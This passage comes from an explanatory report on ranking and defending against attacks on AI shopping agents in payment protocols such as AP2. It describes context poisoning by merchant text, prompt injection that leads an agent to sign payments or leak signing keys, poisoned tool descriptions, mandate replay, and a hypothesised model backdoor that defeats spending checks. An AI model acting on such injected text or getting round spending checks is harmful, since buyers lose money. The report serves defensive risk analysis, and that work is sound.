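The 0.97 is a small discount for attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has observed in production. The full formula also has a discount for existing defences, but Aviv and colleagues leave that discount out to compare threats before anyone has defended against them.

Context poisoning happens when text from a merchant or a tool influences the agent before anyone signs an authorization. Mandate replay happens when somebody reuses a genuine authorization.

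| Feature | Context poisoning | Mandate replay |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tool use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory use | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dynamic identity | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interaction between agents | 0.5 | 0 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 |
| Goal-driven planning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Contextual awareness | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent score** | **6.5** | **4.0** |
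| **CVSS** | **8.3** | **8.9** |

Context poisoning ranks above replay, although replay has the higher CVSS score (8.9 against 8.3). Context poisoning's overall score is 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2, or 7.2, which is in the High band, starting at 7.0. Replay's is 0.97 × (8.9 + 4.0) / 2, or 6.3, which is in the Medium band, starting at 4.0.

Replay scores slightly higher if the shopping agent is a team of sub-agents, because several of them can use one authorization at the same time. This raises the feature for interaction between agents from 0 to 1 and brings the replay score to 6.7, which is still Medium.

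### What the formula favours

CVSS scores have a maximum of 10, so a threat with an agent score of 4 can score at most 0.97 × (10 + 4) / 2, or 6.8. This means that no threat with an agent score of 4 or less can be rated High. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score and no agent features gets 4.9.

This moves deterministic attacks, which work every time, down the list. Aviv and colleagues add a point for non-determinism only when a language model's decision helps the attack succeed, and a point for self-modification only when the agent can change its own code, instructions or settings while running. By default, stolen keys, registry errors and missing evidence get neither point. Without the point for non-determinism, context poisoning would score 6.7 and drop to Medium. It ranks as High partly because it sometimes fails, even though an attacker would prefer an attack that always works.

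Unpredictability may be worth counting when ranking failures. A team can reproduce a deterministic flaw, fix it and test the fix, but it can't be sure that a model that resisted one misleading listing will resist the next. A team that already has a CVSS list of ordinary flaws may also want a second list that shows what is new about agents.

The effect also has limits. Eight threats reach the High band in at least one kind of deployment, and several of them can succeed without a language model making a mistake. These include the one-character change that downgrades AP2 to its older version, the false risk data sent with a stolen card, and the credential provider that mixes up its merchants. The other five High threats are context poisoning, manipulated tool arguments, look-alike tools, confusion over a caller's role, and changed instructions for a sub-agent.

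A threat's band also depends on small choices, such as rounding. Replay in the multi-agent deployment averages 6.95, which rounds to 7.0, before the discount. If a criminal used the attack in a live market and the discount disappeared, the threat would move from Medium to High even though it did no more damage than before. Threats just below a boundary therefore deserve the same attention as those just above it.

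Adding the ten features is also a problem because it assumes that a feature "partly present" is exactly half as bad as one fully present, and that all ten matter equally. Such ratings put things in order but do not measure the distance between them. OWASP has since revised the system. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, and *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The newer OWASP document includes a caveat about this difference between ordering and measuring. It also describes agent features as a "force multiplier", which fits badly with averaging, since averaging lowered the context poisoning score from 8.3 to 7.2. A designer should use the current version to recalculate any score near a boundary.

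The score also leaves out the amount of money at stake, so a replayed mandate for $50 gets the same rating as one for $5,000. It doesn't include the frequency of an attack or the cost of preventing it either.

### Whether other people get the same scores

A single rater assigned the published AIVSS scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight people from universities and industry to rescore 25 of the threats. Everyone rated the same five threats, and each half of the group rated a different ten, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters filled in the 11 CVSS entries and the ten agent features, and the researchers calculated the bands from their answers.

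The result matched the original band in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%), and pairs of raters agreed exactly in 92% of comparisons. Agreement was 0.984 and 0.802 on two statistics that allow for chance and give partial credit when raters are only one band apart, where 1 is perfect. The second has a 95% confidence interval of 0.520 to 0.978, which extends below the researchers' benchmark of 0.61.

The ratings are therefore fairly repeatable, at least at the level of bands. But the bands are broad, so two raters can disagree about several features and still both rate a threat Medium. The questionnaire also specified which deployment to assume, removing a possible source of disagreement. Most importantly, raters who apply the same formula will share any bias in how it ranks threats, so the study cannot show that a High threat costs buyers more than a Medium one.

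A ranking can also only include threats that somebody has thought of. In the comparison described earlier, STRIDE-GPT fully covered 19 of the 48 threats and partly covered 13. It did best on misattributed authority, where it found 8 of 9 threats. It missed most of the accountability threats, so a team that relied on the tool would probably leave many problems with disputes out of its ranking. Another set of runs might find more threats.

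### The case for repairing structural flaws first

Louck starts with the attacks that AIVSS tends to rank lower. He argues that better models will not remove a structural flaw, but repairing the platform once protects every buyer on it. The same root causes appeared in three separately written platforms, so other developers have probably made the same mistakes.

He supports the argument with PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust), the proxy mentioned in the discussion of scope, which makes five kinds of check.

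| What PCAT checks | Attacks in the test | Result | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from registries and marketplaces carry a valid signature | Poisoned description, false address for another agent | Stopped | Registries that sign their answers |
| The payment address belongs to a verified identity | Payment sent to the attacker's wallet | Stopped | A working identity service; without one, PCAT only keeps a log |
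| Web requests are safe | Forged request from another site, malicious redirect, secret in a web address | First two stopped, warning only for the third | A change to the platform for the third |
| Payment records change in a single step | Token spent twice, budget spent twice | Stopped | One database that all copies of PCAT share |
| The caller may use this tool | Checkout without identification, request from the wrong caller | Stopped | Web traffic that passes through PCAT |

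The success rate of nine of the ten attacks fell to zero. PCAT added about 0.02 milliseconds to an ordinary request and 0.2 milliseconds when it had to verify a signature. The test with 10,000 harmless requests implies that the true false-alarm rate for similar requests is below about 0.04%.

Louck says that PCAT requires no change to any platform, but the table shows that two of the checks depend on other firms adopting signatures or identity services. He also counts 14 flaws in places the proxy cannot monitor, such as files, logs and key storage. Six of these are in AP2's sample code, including the unenforced payee limits.

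A more basic weakness of the test is that the same person, Louck, found the attacks, designed the defence against them, chose the harmless requests and measured the outcome. That is a reasonable way to show that a design can work, but attackers who know about PCAT will try something other than the ten attacks it was built to stop. The harmless requests came in ten categories of 1,000 each, so they may also be tidier than real traffic. Louck found and fixed four flaws in PCAT before releasing it, and he recommends an outside review before anyone deploys it.

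None of this weakens his argument for fixing the platforms. A missing permission check is usually easy to add in the platform itself. PCAT is most useful to an operator that depends on a platform it can't change.

### The most immediate risks according to a wider survey

Mao and colleagues ranked failures by urgency. They listed the layers of an agent payment system, such as reasoning, tools, custody of keys and settlement. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a failure in one could cause harm in the other. They identified 12 attack paths, supported by 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports.

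They consider four of the paths the most immediate:

- injected text leads the agent to sign a payment
- a tool gives the agent false data, and the agent decides badly
- a tool changes the payment after the agent has decided correctly
- a compromised software component secretly alters what the agent does

The stated reason is that each of these paths turns something an outsider can influence into a payment the agent is authorized to make. Three other paths do harm more slowly and are harder to notice: corrupt escrow evaluators, gradual manipulation of price data, and payments split to avoid money-laundering checks. Two paths are more speculative. One is a hidden backdoor in a model that defeats spending checks, and the other exploits gaps between regulations.

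That leaves three paths unranked, including the extraction of a signing key by prompt injection, which can be among the most damaging. Mao and colleagues ranked the paths by judgement, without scoring them. The order partly reflects the evidence, because three of the four urgent paths have three directly supporting sources each, while each speculative path has one source.

They respond with defences in five layers, which for the camera would look like this:

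1. **Inputs and tools:** the shopping agent labels merchants' text by origin and verifies a tool before using it.
2. **Context:** a program confirms that each action belongs to this purchase and this merchant.
3. **Payment and keys:** the signing key stays out of the language model's reach, and the credential provider enforces the cap.
4. **Other agents:** sellers and evaluators prove their identity and post deposits.
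5. **Market:** the operator watches totals and patterns over weeks.

Mao and colleagues also rate the overhead of protecting the agent's reasoning. Filtering inputs adds little, while having several models check one another adds a great deal. They call checking the proposed action against a policy the most robust single defence, but rate its overhead as high because it adds delay in fast markets. That delay doesn't matter to a camera buyer who has gone offline, so for this purchase the most robust defence also has fairly low overhead.

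### Why the orders disagree

Three failures show how far apart the rankings are.

| Failure | Aviv and colleagues | Louck | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A merchant's text misleads the agent | High | Semantic, so repairing the platform does not solve it | Among the most immediate |
| An authorization pays twice | Medium | Structural, so repair it first | Not among the 12 paths |
| An escrow evaluator is corrupt | Outside AP2 | Not covered | Slower, but hard to notice |

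Aviv and colleagues assume that developers follow AP2's requirements for cryptography and message formats, but they do consider verifiers that accept an authorization twice. This double-payment threat has a high CVSS score, but the AIVSS formula lowers its rating to Medium because it has few agent features. Other differences between the studies come from what each examined. Louck searched program code, where errors in payment records are easy to see. Mao and colleagues compared several protocols in less detail, and a coding error inside one payment server would not appear as a path between layers.

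They also measure different things, so an attack can easily rank first by one measure and last by another. AIVSS measures how severe an attack is and how much it depends on features of agents. Louck asks whether an attack is certain to work, and Mao and colleagues ask how directly it leads to a payment.

If a marketplace is running new or copied code, Louck's order fits better, because such code may well contain the errors he found. Once testers have confirmed that the code follows AP2, the remaining risk is mostly in what the agent reads, and the other two orders become more useful. Checking who may call a payment tool is a safe early choice under all three orders, because confusion over a caller's role is High under AIVSS, missing permission checks are Louck's largest class, and two of the four urgent paths run through tools.

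### Cost, recovery and the time before anyone notices

None of the three orders includes the price of a defence. Suppose a failure costs buyers *L* dollars a year, a defence prevents a share *e* of it, and the defence costs *C* dollars a year. The loss avoided for each dollar spent is

*eL* / *C*

A cheap repair for a moderate problem can rank above an expensive repair for a serious one. Ranking repairs this way requires an estimate of *L*, but there are no public data on how often these attacks occur in agent markets.

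Irreversible failures deserve more prevention than their size alone would justify. A bank can return a duplicate charge within days, but nobody can recover a cryptocurrency payment to a seller who has vanished.

The total also depends on how long an attack goes unnoticed. A fake shop that takes $500 a day and draws complaints after four days costs buyers $2,000. A misleading listing that makes 20 buyers a day overpay by $14 takes only $280 a day, but those buyers receive a working camera and have no reason to complain, so after 60 days the listing has cost them $16,800. Monitoring can be the better first investment for such a failure, because it ends the attack sooner and provides the missing estimate of *L*.

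### Two rankings for the camera purchase

The following example applies two of these criteria to a marketplace that handles 100,000 camera purchases a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Failure | Defence | Yearly loss without the defence | Share prevented | Yearly cost of the defence | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment token pays twice | Check and update the token in a single step | 100 × $50 = $5,000 | 100% | $250 | $20.00 |
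| A merchant raises the cap to $80 | Trusted surface compares the cap with the buyer's own figure | 300 × $30 = $9,000 | 90% | $500 | $16.20 |
| A misleading listing sells a dearer camera | Code buys the cheapest camera on an approved list | 2,000 × $14 = $28,000 | 50% | $5,000 | $2.80 |
| A fake shop takes the order | Agent looks up the shop in a verified directory | 200 × $50 = $10,000 | 80% | $4,000 | $2.00 |
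| The buyer gets a toy and no ruling | Marketplace holds the payment and hears complaints cheaply | 400 × $50 = $20,000 | 60% | $10,000 | $1.20 |
| Somebody pays with a forged delegation | Verifier checks every grant back to the buyer | 20 × $50 = $1,000 | 90% | $1,000 | $0.90 |

The two leading repairs are small pieces of ordinary code. Their order is uncertain, because the cap would move into first place if double payments occurred 80 times a year instead of 100. The gap between these two and the rest is more reliable, because one of the estimates for the cap would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly six before the misleading listing overtook it.

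The same failures rank differently by reversibility. The next table shows an estimate of how much of each loss buyers eventually recover, and ranks the failures by the unrecovered loss.

| Failure | Share recovered | Loss never recovered | Rank by unrecovered loss | Rank by loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading listing | 10% | $25,200 | 1 | 3 |
| Toy and no ruling | 0% | $20,000 | 2 | 5 |
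| Raised cap | 20% | $7,200 | 3 | 2 |
| Fake shop | 80% | $2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Forged delegation | 70% | $300 | 5 | 6 |
| Double payment | 95% | $250 | 6 | 1 |

The double payment drops from first to last because the duplicate charge is plain in the records, so nearly every buyer gets the money back. The denied ruling rises from fifth to second because, by definition, a buyer who cannot get a ruling recovers nothing. The raised cap stays near the top of both lists. It is easy to prevent, but hard to recover from because the buyer's signature on the $80 limit is genuine.

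Which ranking to use depends partly on whose money is at stake. A buyer cares about losses that nobody refunds, while a payment company also cares about the duplicate charges it has to refund and the complaints it has to answer. Counting only unrecovered losses avoided per dollar spent combines the criteria and ranks the raised cap first at about $13, followed by the misleading listing at about $2.50, the denied ruling at $1.20 and the double payment at $1. The double payment is still worth repairing early because the $250 repair costs less than debating whether to do it.

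### Checks that other checks rely on

Both tables treat the six failures as separate, which can mislead. Forged delegation ranks last or nearly last only because the credential provider enforces the $50 cap. If a forged grant gave access to a saved card with $2,000 available, the yearly loss would be $40,000, and the same defence would prevent $36 of losses per dollar spent, more than any other in the table. The credential provider therefore has to be enforcing the cap before anyone decides to postpone the delegation checks.

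Some checks give no protection until another one works. A credential provider can compare a payment with the limits in the mandate, but if it accepts mandates signed by anyone, an attacker can set those limits. Louck found this flaw in one version of AP2's sample code, which accepted any signer when the file of trusted certificates was missing. Verifying signatures has to come first, even if nobody has yet exploited the gap.

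Two checks that rely on the same information also protect less than they seem to, as does a panel of evaluators that all run the same model. In the $80 demonstration, the shopping agent and the consent sub-agent both relied on the merchant's explanation. A second check is most valuable when it uses data the attacker cannot reach, such as a cap the buyer typed into the trusted surface.

Several attacks may also share a step. The two chained attacks that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated fail if a designer removes any one step, so it makes sense to remove the easiest one, or one that appears in other attacks. Both chains use a tool server that the attacker controls, so fixing in advance which server may answer each tool call, and in what format, would interfere with both.

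An enforced list of payees protects against even more failures. It blocks payment to a fake shop when the mandate names the real one, limits what a thief can do with the agent's key, and stops a payment service from accepting the attacker's address. It does not help if the fake shop got onto the list before the buyer signed.

Designers should check whether an attack chain needs all its stages. Louck's three-stage attack on CoralOS used a poisoned description, a leaked secret and finally a false payment address, but he also showed that the false address works by itself. Defending against only the first two stages would leave the payment exposed, so designers should defend against the last stage first.

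### When to pay for losses instead of preventing them

Some failures will remain after every worthwhile repair. Let *q* be the chance that a purchase fails in a certain way, *L* the buyer's loss and *h* the cost of handling a claim. If a defence prevents a share *e* of these failures and costs *c* per purchase, it is worth having when

*eq*(*L* + *h*) > *c*

If one purchase in 200 brings the wrong camera, and each mistake causes a $50 loss and a claim that costs $10 to handle, an inspection that catches 80% of the mistakes is worth up to 24 cents per purchase. A courier who charges $2 to open and check each parcel costs far more than that, so the marketplace should refund the affected buyers instead.

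*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a proposed Agentic Risk Standard, which applies financial guarantees to work done by agents. The paper argues that language models are unpredictable by nature, so technical safeguards can make failure less likely but never guarantee a result. Other industries handle the same problem with financial guarantees. A builder, for instance, may buy a performance bond, which compensates the client if the building is not finished.

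The standard distinguishes fee-only jobs from fund-involving jobs. In a fee-only job, the customer risks no more than the price of the service. Escrow is enough because an evaluator can examine the result before the provider gets the fee. In a fund-involving job, such as currency trading, the customer has to hand over money before anyone can judge the outcome. Escrow of the fee doesn't protect that money, so an underwriter (a firm paid to take on risk) may promise to cover the loss.

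If the camera's seller agrees to wait for the $50 until delivery, escrow covers the risk. If the agent has to pay an outside shop in advance, the $50 is at risk and insurance becomes relevant. The buyer then pays a premium set by the underwriter, who may also ask the agent's operator to pledge money as collateral, which the operator loses if the job fails.

Hua and colleagues use a simple pricing model in their simulation. The underwriter begins with an imperfect estimate of the risk. If *p* is the true chance of failure, *n* the share of bad jobs that the underwriter takes for good ones, and *f* the share of good jobs it takes for bad ones, its estimate is

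*r* = *p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The collateral is a share *s* of the money at risk, *M*. This share follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for safe jobs and close to one for risky ones. The premium covers what the collateral doesn't, plus a margin *m* for costs and profit:

premium = *r*(1 − *s*)*M*(1 + *m*)

Suppose the true risk for the camera is 2%, and the underwriter misses 10% of bad jobs and wrongly suspects 1% of good ones. It then estimates the risk at 2.8%. If the curve sets collateral at 3% of the $50 price and the margin is 20%, the operator pledges about $1.50 and the buyer pays a premium of about $1.62. Without insurance, the buyer's expected loss is $1. Most of the difference comes from the 1% of good jobs that the underwriter wrongly suspects, because good jobs are much more common than bad ones. A buyer who can easily bear a $50 loss should decline the insurance.

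Insurance makes more sense for a firm whose agent spends $50,000 at a time and could not absorb the loss. Under this model, even a very risky job can have a low premium, because the collateral covers almost all of the loss. But an operator may refuse to pledge that much. Hua and colleagues assume that the chance that an operator agrees falls from 90% when the collateral is negligible to 10% when it equals the full amount.

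Under the standard, a person has to accept the premium or explicitly take on the risk before the money is released, so the camera buyer would have to do one or the other before going offline. The buyer should also decide then whether the premium counts towards the $50 cap.

The simulation covers 5,000 jobs with invented failure rates, which Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match to real ones. It can test whether the rules work together, but it can't show what insurance would cost in an actual market. Two of the co-authors work at t54.ai, which publishes the software for the standard.

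The simulated jobs are also independent, and whether a failure is insurable depends on this assumption. If each of 100,000 purchases has a separate 2% chance of failing, the underwriter can expect about 2,000 claims a year, give or take a hundred, and can set aside $100,000 to pay them. Suppose instead that one software flaw has a 2% chance of ruining all the purchases together. The average loss is still $100,000, but in a bad year the claims come to $5 million, and an underwriter that has saved only for the average cannot pay. Flaws in shared code and widely used models create this second kind of risk. A marketplace should prevent them as far as it can, and reserve compensation for scattered mistakes such as a wrong parcel or an agent's poor choice.

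Compensation also has to suit the harm. A refund makes up for a $50 camera that never arrived, but it cannot make a leaked address private again. Paying a claim requires someone to establish that the loss occurred, so a marketplace with missing records or corrupt evaluators cannot rely on insurance until it has fixed those problems.
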